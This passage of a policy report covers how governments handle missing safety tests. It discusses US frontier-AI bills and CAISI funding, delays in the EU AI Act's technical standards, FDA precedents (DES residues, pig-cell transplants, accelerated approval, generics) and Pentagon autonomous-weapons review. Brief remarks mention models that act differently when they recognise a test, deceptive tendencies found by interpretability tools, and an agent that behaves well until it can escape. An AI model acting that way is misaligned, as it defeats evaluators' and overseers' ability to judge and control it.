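Under OpenAI's blueprint, the government would do most of the work and bear most of the cost. CAISI would develop methods for measuring self-improvement, certify assessors and give grants to organisations that build new evaluations. OpenAI sets no date for this. It asks CAISI to treat self-improvement as urgent, but would make evaluations compulsory only once the agency had enough expertise and capacity.

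FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the June House draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI. That is about $20 million for each of the five or so frontier developers, and more in one year than Britain set aside for the whole of Safeguarded AI. Another House bill, the American Leadership in AI Act, would provide CAISI with $10 million, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. Khan expects a shortage of people more than of computers, because running a model for a test is fairly cheap but the experts can earn far more in industry.

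In July, the sponsors of the House draft introduced its main provisions on frontier models as the first FRONTIER Act. *FRONTIER Act section by section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes 180-day deadlines for three sets of rules and provisions for licensing the verification organisations. Although officials can write rules for licensing testers in 180 days, they cannot count on researchers to invent a test for loss of control in that time.

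The July bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), defines a catastrophic risk partly as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. In the June draft, the harm did not have to come from a single incident, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Under the new definition, a model that helped criminals commit thousands of separate frauds could cause more than $1 billion in losses without qualifying. The risk must also be "foreseeable and material", but a verifier could not tell from those words whether a one-in-a-hundred chance is too high, or a one-in-a-million chance.

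The SAFE AI Act would delay most of its measures for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call its biggest problem. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 about five months apart, and at that pace it would release three more models before then. But Khan expects the tests to take years to develop, so 18 months is also very little time. An earlier start would bring more models under the law, but the standards would be based on weaker tests. The emergency power is therefore the most useful part of the bill for the first year and a half, because it would take effect almost immediately. Officials could use it against a visibly dangerous model, though an unfinished test alone would hardly count as "serious and immediate danger".

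Other lawmakers have tried to start on the missing measurements separately. The Office of Rep. Whitesides describes a bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, that would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems research and develop their successors. The bill responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. CAISI could begin tracking before Congress agrees on what a bad result should prevent.

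### What the government does while it waits

The White House changed its position quickly in 2026. Less than three months before the June House draft, it told Congress to "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI", according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. In June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process for the government to review frontier models before release.

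In practice the process seems less voluntary than that. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. The administration is reportedly already holding back releases without stating what a model must do to pass. Without stated criteria, officials can act on vague evidence, as OpenAI did when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, but outsiders cannot tell whether a decision was made for safety or political reasons. Amodei asks for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions" in any law that lets the government block models. Hashim thinks fear of such treatment explains why Anthropic's leaked bill made blocking so hard.

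The government has set firmer dates for the companies' internal procedures. On 29 September, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors. This is a small version of the sequencing problem that Khan found in OpenAI's blueprint, and it should do little harm. However, the standards are for companies' internal controls, and an auditor can confirm that a company followed its procedures without knowing whether its model would obey its operators.

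## The EU AI Act's duties that waited for technical standards

Under the MONITOR Act, a model would stay off the market until a regulator approved it, even if that meant waiting for a test. In November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the reverse for part of the AI Act. Companies could keep selling AI systems, and their safety duties would start once there were technical standards for meeting them. In 2026 the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, accepted a delay but set fixed dates for the duties to start instead of tying them to the standards.

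The duties apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) gives systems used in critical infrastructure, hiring and law enforcement as examples. A second group is AI in products that already need an outside safety check, such as many medical devices. The delay did not affect the start date of the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models.

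### How a standard shows compliance

Since 1985, many EU product laws have set only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to harmonised standards, which a recognised European standards body writes at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has reviewed a standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a company following it meets the requirements it covers. This is called the presumption of conformity. A company may choose not to follow the standard, but it must then prove compliance in another way. The Commission explained this system in a reply to the European Ombudsman.

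The Act requires high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to be appropriately accurate. It does not specify how to measure that software's accuracy or how much is enough, and leaves much of the method to technical standards. A standard could describe which job applications to test the software on and how to compare its errors across groups of applicants. Without one, a company has to design its own test and hope that the regulator accepts it.

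The Commission asked for these standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. According to the European Ombudsman, the Commission sent the request to two private bodies, the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its counterpart for electrical technology, CENELEC. The Commission's revised request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), lists ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where applicable, the standards must include testing methods and "objectively verifiable criteria".

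### Why the standards were late

Euronews (2025) reported in April that standards due in August 2025 would not be ready until 2026. In June the Commission revised its request for the standards but still set a deadline of 31 August, ten weeks away. In October CEN and CENELEC told their AI committee to set up a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (CEN-CENELEC, 2025) gives the last quarter of 2026 as the new target. The old schedule would have given companies eleven months to apply the standards before the first high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Under the new schedule, those duties would have started before the standards were ready.

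Part of the delay arose because the Commission had based its 2023 request on a draft of the Act and had to revise it to match the final text. The Commission also described the subject as "technically complex and novel". The standards writer adamleonsmith adds that the standards bodies had limited resources and little time, and had to build consensus in one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. The drafters could not simply copy international standards, because those standards had no equivalent for some of the Act's requirements.

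The first standard adopted was EN 18286, on quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's decision citing it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. It covers how a company organises its work. Such procedures are easier to standardise than test results, because a company can have an excellent procedure for measuring accuracy before anyone has agreed how accurate its product must be. The standards for logging and cybersecurity were still drafts in July, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026) and *prEN 18282* (2026).

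If the remaining standards appear at the end of 2026 and the Commission again takes about three months to cite them, companies will be able to rely on them from around the end of March 2027. That would be eight months before the first duties are now due to start, compared with eleven months in the original plan.

### From a condition to a fixed date

The Commission's proposal, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, would have started the duties a set time after the Commission confirmed that companies had adequate support. This support could include standards, common specifications (technical rules that the Commission writes itself) or guidance. If the Commission never confirmed this, the duties would have started on a final date.

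| Version | Listed uses, such as hiring | AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| Original Act, 2024 | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Commission proposal, November 2025 | Six months after the Commission confirms support, and no later than 2 December 2027 | Twelve months after the Commission confirms support, and no later than 2 August 2028 |
| Adopted law, July 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

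Parliament approved the amended law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), took effect on 27 July, six days before the first duties would have started.

Parliament and the Council kept the Commission's final dates and dropped the condition. Under the law's preamble, the Commission should ensure that standards and other support are ready "in due time", but the duties will start even if that support is not ready. Nobody has to decide whether the support is adequate. Under the proposal, the Commission would have decided this while facing pressure from companies to wait and from campaigners to hurry.

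Standards still matter for some products. Certain EU product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer may do this only if it has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for such systems. If these do not exist in August 2028, the manufacturer will have to use an outside assessor. It would then have to spend more money and perhaps more time, whereas under the Commission's proposal late standards could have postponed its duties.

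### Undefined duties or a reward for delay

The business argument for postponement is that a company cannot reliably meet a requirement nobody has defined. It might pay for one testing system in 2026 and have to replace it when the standard arrives. The preamble supports much of this argument, stating that late standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected and that some countries had also been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the duties. The Commission had also missed its deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidance on high-risk systems, according to FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Implementation Faces Further Delays as August 2026 Deadline Approaches*.

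This is a good argument for giving companies more time on accuracy and robustness, where reasonable engineers could choose quite different tests. It is weaker for duties such as logging, which a company can start without a detailed standard. But Parliament and the Council postponed all these duties together.

One duty in the same law took effect without a technical standard. Since 2 December 2026 the law has banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A company whose image generator could foreseeably be misused for this must have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The preamble suggests measures such as filters and training the model to refuse, but companies must decide for themselves what is adequate. They had just over four months to do so. Lawmakers were evidently willing to impose a loosely defined duty quickly when they considered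 the harm urgent.

The main argument against postponement is that it rewards slow standard-setting. Companies that will be subject to the duties can help write the standards, and when the standards were late, the duties for listed uses were postponed by 16 months. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that civil-society groups urged EU leaders in November 2026 to support full enforcement of the Act.

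For some products the benefit will last much longer than 16 months. The Act exempts a system already on the market when the duties begin, unless its design later changes significantly. The 2026 law makes clear that if a company has lawfully sold a single unit by then, it can keep selling units of the same type and model. A company that first sells a hiring system in November 2027 can therefore sell the same design in 2030 without meeting the high-risk duties, while a rival that launches an identical system in January 2028 must meet them from the start. Under the original date, both would have had to comply.

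This exemption may end sooner for software that changes often, depending on what regulators consider a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. But a private company with a stable product could keep the exemption for years, and it has a reason to launch before the deadline even if waiting a few months would make the product safer. Parliament and the Council could have avoided this by setting a compliance deadline for all existing systems, as they did for those intended for public authorities.

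### Who writes the standards

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that AI standard-setting was "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies". The group had asked the Commission for the affiliations of the experts on the committee, and the Commission answered that it held no documents showing them. The group wanted the experts' affiliations, the clients of any consultants and the minutes of meetings made public.

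The Commission can influence the standards, although it cannot write their technical content. Seven of its officials are registered with the committee as observers, who can attend meetings and comment on drafts but cannot vote. In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts then available. The Commission can also refuse to cite a finished standard. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that ANEC, which represents consumers, also contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning.

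The work is harder for outsiders to follow. A contributor to the AI Standards Hub writes that getting a clear picture of it had required access to committee meetings or piecing together fragments of minutes and draft work programmes.

The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) concludes that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of their standards before approving them. The Ombudsman still encouraged the Commission to press those bodies to be more open.

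None of this evidence shows that anyone deliberately slowed the standards. According to the Commission's summary, the complaint concerns influence and secrecy rather than delay. A new subject, an unfinished law and a large committee that works by consensus could easily explain a year's delay.

Deliberate delay would be difficult to detect, however, because an expert's objection to a draft could look the same whether the expert was being careful or stalling. Publishing who employs each expert would not prove that anyone was stalling, but it would let outsiders check whether the objections that held up a draft came mainly from experts at companies that gained from waiting.

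The Commission can also limit the damage by writing common specifications. In April 2025, before it proposed postponing the duties, its spokesperson told Euronews that it might consider "temporary alternative solutions" if the standards were late. A credible plan to write common specifications would discourage stalling, because a company that delayed the standard would risk having to follow a text it had less chance to influence.

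### When delay stops paying

The Commission's proposal would have let companies benefit from late standards only up to a certain date. If the Commission had confirmed on 2 February 2027 that the standards and other support were adequate, the duties for hiring systems would have started six months later, on 2 August. Each month's delay in the standards would have given companies another month without the duties, until 2 June 2027. Delay beyond then would have gained them nothing, because the duties would have started on 2 December anyway. Without that final date, each further month of delay would have postponed the duties by another month.

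The adopted law removes this reward if the dates hold. The duties apply to hiring systems from 2 December 2027, whether or not the standards are ready. Companies that expect to face these duties now have a reason to want the standards early, because each month of delay leaves them less time to prepare, though they may still press for undemanding standards.

The original deadline of 2 August 2026 was also a fixed date. The original *EU AI Act* did not make the duties depend on standards, yet lawmakers postponed them largely because the standards were late. A company could reasonably conclude that another delay would bring another postponement. If the main standards are still missing in the summer of 2027, businesses will be able to repeat the argument that succeeded in 2026, with equal reason. The Commission could weaken that argument by having common specifications ready by then, so that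 companies would know what to do even if the standards were late again.

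## Medicines that waited for a test, and medicines sold before one

The EU postponed some of its AI duties because the standards for meeting them were late, but in 1962 the US Congress imposed a new duty on drug makers without waiting for anyone to define the test. Until then a company had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only that a drug was safe. Under the new law, a company also needed evidence that a new drug was effective before selling it. The evidence had to come from "adequate and well-controlled" investigations, which usually means trials comparing the drug with a placebo or another treatment. The FDA did not define these trials in detail until 1970. The law also covered drugs that the agency had approved since 1938, but companies could keep selling these while panels of the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the evidence, so some ineffective drugs stayed on sale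 for years. By 1984 the review covered 3,443 products, and the FDA had found 1,051, nearly a third, ineffective.

### A residue that nobody could find

The same act changed the rule on cancer-causing substances in meat. Since 1958, the Delaney Clause had forbidden the FDA to approve any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals. This barred new approvals of diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone that makes cattle grow faster, but companies with approvals from before 1958 could keep selling it. Merrill (1988), in *FDA's Implementation of the Delaney Clause*, explains that Congress wanted all makers to compete on equal terms. Its exception, the DES proviso, allows a carcinogen in animal feed if it does not harm the animal and if "no residue" will be found in the meat, milk or eggs by an FDA-approved method.

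The law left industry to develop the method. *The Food and Drug Administration's Discretion to Approve Methods of Detection* (1995), a Department of Justice legal opinion, traces what lawmakers expected. In 1960 some witnesses feared that officials would press a "never-ending search" for finer tests and use the results to cancel permissions already given. The health secretary, Arthur Flemming, promised to change an approved test only when new science clearly showed the need. Representative Leonor Sullivan feared the opposite, that people would eat residues the tests of the day could not find. She tried to delete the exception in 1962 but failed.

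Both fears proved justified. Before 1971, tests found no DES in beef liver if farmers stopped using it 48 hours before slaughter. That year new methods found some, and the FDA extended the waiting period to seven days. By mid-1972 the new methods were still finding residues, so the agency banned DES in feed. It banned implants under the skin in 1973, after studies with radioactively labelled DES found traces 120 days after implantation. The drug and the law had stayed the same while chemists' instruments improved. Merrill cites an estimate that the smallest detectable amount of DES fell from 100 parts per billion in 1958 to one part per billion or less by 1979.

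The manufacturers challenged the bans in court and won in 1974 because the FDA had denied them a hearing. The FDA also could not rely on the Delaney Clause, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1974), because it had not approved the test that found the residues. The approved test, which depended on how the uteruses of mice responded, was outdated and had found nothing, so the drug stayed legal even though better tests had found it in meat.

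The FDA restored the DES approvals and began withdrawing its approval of the mouse test instead. In 1979 the FDA's commissioner concluded that nobody had shown the mouse test, or any other method, to be acceptable, and that low levels of DES would appear in meat even when farmers followed the approved instructions (Federal Register, 1979). This time the ban lasted, but it came eight years after the first new test results, and farmers had used DES for much of that time.

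### From "none found" to one in a million

The FDA meanwhile needed a rule for other carcinogenic animal drugs. It had first asked for the best practical test available, which kept changing. By 1970 it generally required a test that could measure two parts per billion. This standard was stable, but it was the same for weak and strong carcinogens.

In 1973 the FDA proposed to base the required sensitivity of a test on cancer risk. Toxicologists would give animals large doses of the drug, count the tumours and extrapolate down to the small doses people might eat. Suppose the animal results imply that 10 parts per billion in a person's whole diet, over a lifetime, adds a cancer risk of one in 100,000. If risk is proportional to dose, one part per billion adds a risk of one in a million. The FDA would then require a test that could detect the drug at the concentration matching its chosen risk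 level, after allowing for how much of the diet the food makes up.

The FDA proposed a risk level of one in 100 million in 1973 and relaxed it to one in a million in 1977, saying this would not significantly compromise public health. If risk is proportional to the amount of residue, the change allowed a hundred times as much residue. A court struck down the 1977 regulation because the FDA had not let the public comment on changes to it, and the final version did not appear until 1987.

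That version also defined "no residue" as any amount below the one-in-a-million level, even if the approved test had detected it. The Department of Justice rejected this definition in 1995. It said the FDA could choose how sensitive the approved test must be, and did not have to adopt a more sensitive test whenever one appeared, but could not call a residue that the approved test had found "no residue". FDA's *Revision of the Definition of the Term "No Residue"* (2002) deleted the definition. The risk level now determines how sensitive the approved test must be, and that test must find no residue.

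This gives companies an incentive to use less sensitive tests. Suppose the one-in-a-million level for a drug in beef liver is five parts per billion. A company whose test can confirm residues down to one part per billion must keep cattle off the drug until the level falls below one. A rival whose test can only confirm residues down to five can send its cattle to slaughter sooner, although both tests meet the FDA's standard. The agency acknowledged that some waiting periods might become longer but expected the cost to be very small. Nobody commented on the proposal.

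The Delaney Clause was less durable when it threatened a product consumers wanted. In 1977 the FDA proposed to ban the sweetener saccharin after a Canadian study found that it caused tumours in rats. Consumers, manufacturers and doctors who treated diabetic children protested. Congress blocked the ban that year despite the test result, and by 1988 it had renewed the block four times.

### Pig cells and a virus that might spread

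In the 1990s companies began testing pig cells in people with Parkinson's disease and other conditions, and hoped eventually to transplant whole pig organs. Every pig carries porcine endogenous retroviruses (PERVs), viruses built into its DNA. In March 1997 Robin Weiss and colleagues in London reported that these viruses could infect human cells in the laboratory. If a patient caught one, it might spread to people who had never agreed to join a trial.

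On 16 October 1997 the FDA put every US trial using pig tissue on hold. According to a 2001 guideline from the U.S. Public Health Service, the FDA required the companies and researchers running the trials to develop sensitive and specific laboratory tests that did not yet exist, one to look for infectious virus in the pig tissue before a transplant and another to screen patients afterwards. They also had to write consent forms that explained the risk.

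The agency's advisers met that December and disagreed about what to do in the meantime. Seachrist reported in the trade publication BioWorld that about 100 patients had already received pig brain cells or had their blood passed over pig liver cells. Genetic tests had found no PERVs in their blood. But some common human viruses do not show up in such tests and can be found only through the patient's antibodies, and nobody yet had an antibody test for PERVs. There was also no animal model that could show whether the virus would make people ill. One panel member, a Harvard microbiologist, would not transplant tissue that carried a known infectious agent without much more laboratory evidence. The chairman, a transplant surgeon, did not want to deny patients something helpful when nobody was sure of a danger.

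Most of the panel favoured letting some trials proceed while researchers studied animals and the patients already treated. An FDA official pointed out that the reasoning was partly circular, because the agency needed data to allow trials and needed trials to get data. Relias Media's *Xenograft infection control guidelines near final form* quotes a government scientist who thought that only "having the courage to do the experiments" would show whether the infection risk was real.

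The interruption seems to have lasted months rather than years for at least one company. Seachrist (1998) reports that by early 1998 Diacrin, a Massachusetts firm, was completing a first trial of pig cells for Huntington's disease and had started a larger one for Parkinson's. Its partner Genzyme had agreed to pay the first $10 million of their joint research and 75% of the cost after that. In July 1998 an FDA committee unanimously approved the panel's report recommending that trials be allowed, according to the Pink Sheet's *Xenotransplantation*. The FDA did not expect to issue general guidance on the assays until late that year. Trials could therefore restart before the agency had written down what every test must do.

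Companies and public laboratories shared the work on the tests. Imutran, a British subsidiary of the drug maker Novartis, ran the largest early study with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In 1999 they reported no active infection in 160 people who had received pig tissue, although 23 still had pig cells in their blood. By the 3/n rule, 160 clean results are consistent with an infection rate of up to about 2%. That would be tolerable for many treatments, but perhaps not for one that might start an epidemic. This also assumes that the tests missed no infections. Frontline's *the business of xenotransplantation* reports that researchers soon developed more sensitive tests, and that Britain's regulator thought these cast doubt on the study's reassuring result.

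The evidence has since become stronger. *Porcine Endogenous Retroviruses and Xenotransplantation, 2021* (Denner, 2021) reports that the virus had not passed to any diabetic patient in trials of pig islet cells, which make insulin.

Even with a virus test, researchers did not yet have a useful treatment. In 2001 Diacrin and Genzyme announced that Parkinson's patients given pig cells had improved no more than patients who had the surgery without them. Whole organs faced a bigger obstacle because the recipient's immune system destroyed them. No pig heart had then survived more than 39 days in a monkey or other primate. Hawthorne, Pierson and colleagues (2025), in *International Xenotransplantation Association (IXA) Position Paper on the History, Current Status*, describe how genetic changes to the pigs and new drugs helped overcome this rejection. A May 2024 count found a recent increase in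 pig organ transplants, including two hearts, two kidneys and a liver given to living patients as treatment. The FDA has since allowed a trial that will pump the blood of up to 20 patients through a pig liver outside the body, according to Neergaard of the Associated Press.

The American hold also did not stop transplants elsewhere. Hawthorne and colleagues count 29 sets of trials or treatments with animal cells or organs between 1995 and 2010, in 12 countries, nine of which had no specific national rules in line with the World Health Organization's guidelines. In Mexico, for example, doctors implanted pig islet cells in adolescents when the country had no rules on such transplants. A virus that escaped there could have spread to the United States, so the FDA's condition protected Americans only in part.

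### Selling the drug before the confirming trial

The FDA's accelerated approval pathway, which began in 1992 during the AIDS epidemic, lets a company sell a drug before showing that it helps patients. The company may rely on a surrogate, a measure that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. For example, the FDA might approve a cancer drug because it shrinks tumours, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, usually while it sells the drug.

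*Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a 2022 report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examined how accelerated approval was working.

| Accelerated approvals, 1992 to 2021 | Number |
|---|---|
| All approvals examined | 278 |
| Confirmatory trials still incomplete in May 2022 | 104 |
| Of those, with at least one trial past its original completion date | 35 |
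| Of those, more than five years late | 4 |

The most overdue trial was nearly 12 years late. The 35 late cases made up a third of the approvals with incomplete trials, but only about an eighth of all accelerated approvals. The count of 35 leaves out trials that had finished late before May 2022, so it understates how often trials ran late. From 2018 to 2021, the government health programmes Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion on the 18 drugs in these cases.

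Companies have ordinary reasons for finishing follow-up trials late. Medical Economics' *FDA accelerates drug approvals but then some follow up trials lag* mentions two that the inspector general found: doctors change their usual treatment during a trial, and one company sells the drug to another. But a company also earns money from the drug while the trial runs, and could lose the product if the trial fails. Patients have less reason to join because they can get the drug from their own doctor without risking a placebo.

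This matters more if the surrogate is poor. Of 15 surrogates used in cancer trials from 2005 to 2022, only one correlated strongly with overall survival, according to an analysis cited in CenterWatch's *New Trial Designs Needed to Make Accelerated Approval Work, FDA Leaders Say*. Drugs approved on a weakly correlated surrogate may still extend survival, but only the confirmatory trial can show whether they do.

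Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth, failed its confirmatory trial. The FDA had approved it in February 2011 because an earlier trial found fewer births before 37 weeks among women who received it, which the agency took as a surrogate for healthier babies. Results from the confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women came out in 2019. Among women who received the drug, 11.0% gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% of those who received a placebo, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Babies in the drug group were no healthier than those in the placebo group.

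FDA staff proposed withdrawing Makena in October 2020, but the manufacturer contested the proposal, and the hearing did not take place until October 2022. The agency withdrew approval in April 2023. Doctors had prescribed the drug for eight years before the result arrived and could prescribe it for four more afterwards. The missing evidence therefore caused only two-thirds of the delay, and the procedure for acting on it caused the rest.

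In December 2022 Congress addressed both problems. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, the FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and companies must report on progress every six months. The law also gave the agency a faster procedure for withdrawing a drug and made it an offence for a company not to pursue its trial diligently.

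Some evidence suggests this will help. In 2022 FDA cancer specialists reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on cancer approvals that were later withdrawn. Withdrawal took a median of 3.8 years if the confirmatory trial was already running when the agency granted approval, and 7.3 years if it was not. The two groups of drugs may have differed in other ways, and the figures predate the new law.

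Four years is too short to see whether trials now finish sooner, since many take longer than that. RAPS describes a study of late trials that calls for researchers to monitor whether the law reduces delays. Another inspector general review, HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (January 2025), found problems with 3 of the 24 drugs it examined. Those findings concern how the FDA used the pathway and do not show whether trials now finish sooner.

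### When a missing test protects the original maker

A generic drug is a copy that other companies can sell once patents and other legal protections no longer block it. Its maker must show that the copy is equivalent to the original but does not have to repeat the original trials. This is easy for an ordinary tablet. A few dozen volunteers take both versions, and a laboratory measures how much of the drug reaches their blood. The FDA generally accepts the copy if the ratio of the two measurements, including its margin of error, lies between 80% and 125%.

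This method does not work well for a drug that acts before it reaches the blood, such as an inhaled asthma drug. It also does not help if nobody knows exactly what the original drug contains. Until the FDA accepts another test, the original drug's maker has no generic competition, even if its patents have expired. In these cases, the default of "no release" protects an existing product as well as the public.

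The original maker can also file a citizen petition asking the FDA to demand a harder test. Vancocin, a capsule for a dangerous gut infection, acts in the gut and barely enters the blood. In 2006 the FDA said that makers of copies could show equivalence by testing how the capsules dissolved in the laboratory instead of running trials in patients. The drug's owner, ViroPharma, objected. According to a complaint by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, the company made 43 submissions to the FDA and filed three lawsuits over the next six years. In April 2012 the FDA rejected the petition and approved three generic versions on the same day. The FTC sued in 2017, but the courts dismissed the case because the conduct had ended years earlier.

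Most such petitions fail. Michael Carrier and Carl Minniti studied petitions filed between 2011 and 2015 that asked the FDA to act against pending generic drugs. Brand-name companies filed 92% of them, and the FDA granted 8%. An earlier study by Carrier and Daryl Wander found that the FDA rejected about four in five of the petitions that brand-name companies filed against generics from 2001 to 2010. Both studies include petitions about patents, labels and other matters as well as missing tests.

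Companies have reason to file petitions that rarely succeed if delay is valuable. A drug with sales of $1 billion a year brings in about $83 million a month, far more than a petition costs to write. Congress recognised this in 2007, when it told the FDA not to delay a generic because of a petition unless public health required it. It also gave the FDA 180 days to reply to a petition, and cut this to 150 days in 2012.

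Some objections are sound, however. Premarin, a hormone treatment made from the urine of pregnant mares, contains a complicated mixture of oestrogens, and its maker argued that synthetic copies left out an important one. In 1997 the FDA refused to approve such copies because nobody had adequately established what Premarin's active ingredients were. A regulator that dismissed every petition from a company with a financial interest would have missed this problem.

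The US now has a source of money for the missing tests. Since 2012 generic drug makers have paid fees to the FDA, at first about $299 million a year in total, and the agency spends roughly $20 million a year of this on research into generics. Much of that research looks for ways to show that complicated products are equivalent. No single company has much reason to pay for a test that its rivals could use for free, but all of them benefit if the FDA develops the test and publishes the method.

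Even with a published test method, a generic copy of a medicine can take years to be approved. The asthma inhaler Advair had been on the US market for more than a decade when the FDA issued draft advice in 2013 on how to show that a copy was equivalent. The FDA recommended laboratory tests of the inhaler, blood measurements in volunteers and a trial in patients. It approved the first generic version in January 2019.

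### Which of these rules would work for AI

Drug regulators have an advantage over AI regulators because a medicine stays the same while they study it. DES was the same molecule in 1979 as in 1958, so the FDA's slow decision still applied to the product on sale. AI models change much faster. Makena's confirmatory result came eight years after approval, and at its recent pace Anthropic would release about 19 models in that time. A long trial of one model could still be useful if its results applied to later ones, but nobody can assume they do.

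Outcomes are also easier to count in medicine. Two doctors will agree on whether a baby was born before 35 weeks, but two evaluators may disagree about whether a model's answer was deceptive or merely wrong. Measuring the DES in a liver does not change the amount, whereas some models behave differently when they recognise a test. These problems are smaller for AI with a narrow job. A hospital could run an ordinary trial of a system that reads scans and count the cancers it missed, provided that the developer did not change the system during the trial.

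Lawmakers could fairly easily copy the rule that a confirmatory trial must be under way before approval. They could let a developer release a model with limits only if independent researchers had already started a specified study and had the access and money to finish it. As Makena shows, the law would also need a quick way to withdraw the model if the study went badly.

The residue rule is harder to copy. If a law required that an approved method find "no deceptive tendencies" in a model, a more sensitive interpretability tool could make models already on sale illegal, just as better chemistry did with DES. The FDA solved this problem by working out how much residue mattered and requiring a test sensitive enough to find that amount. It could do this because toxicologists had a rough way to convert a dose into a risk of cancer. Nobody can yet say how much harm would follow from a given amount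 of deception found in a model.

The pig trials are the closest parallel to the fear of losing control of an AI, because the harm could have spread far beyond the patients who accepted the risk. The FDA let the trials resume with incomplete tests, which was reasonable because doctors could follow a few patients closely and stop if one became infected. Small, monitored releases could protect against many AI failures in the same way. They would not protect against an agent that behaves well until it can escape, because it might be impossible to stop by the time anyone noticed a failure.

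## Autonomous weapons and the missing means of testing them

Unlike the FDA, which judges medicines that other organisations want to sell, the US Defense Department writes and applies the release condition for autonomous weapons that it orders, pays for and uses itself. The rule is Directive 3000.09, which the department first issued in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and revised in January 2023. It requires rigorous testing of weapons that choose their own targets, and requires officials to develop new methods for that testing.

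The Department of Defense's revised *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without further action by an operator. A drone that searches an area and attacks any tank it finds is autonomous, while a missile that homes in on a tank a soldier picked is only semi-autonomous.

The directive does not ban such weapons, although Lawfare reports that many people, including some inside the department, believe it does. It calls for designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a commander might meet that standard by deciding when and where to launch the drone. It does not require a person to approve each attack, and according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in department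 policy.

### Two reviews and the ways around them

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops use it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the under secretary for research the first time and the under secretary for acquisition the second. Before the second approval, the officials must verify, among other things, that testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it does not behave as intended. By default, the weapon is not released unless all three approve.

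The directive does not define a passing result. Tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected, and designers must reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. Some allowance is unavoidable because any weapon that fires could hit the wrong target. But the directive leaves the under secretary for research to oversee the development of new test methods and the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. More than ten years after the first version, the department was still looking for both a method and an acceptance criterion, and it had set no date for either.

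The main exemption from the senior review covers operator-supervised systems that defend a base, ship or vehicle by attacking objects such as incoming missiles. Armies have used such systems for decades, but they can still fail badly. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot system had wrongly classified the Tornado as a missile.

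The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver does not remove the separate duty to test, but it means no senior official has to confirm that the tests were good enough.

It is unclear whether the review has ever stopped a weapon. A spokesperson said in 2019 that the department had not yet required any weapon to go through it (Breaking Defense 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) reports that an official at a January 2023 briefing declined to tell campaigners whether that had changed. Breaking Defense suggests that either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or the department had granted waivers. Developers may also have avoided proposing weapons that would need the review, which CSIS calls "incredibly rigorous". If so, the directive discouraged some weapons without anyone deciding to forbid them.

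### Why a weapon that learns is hard to test

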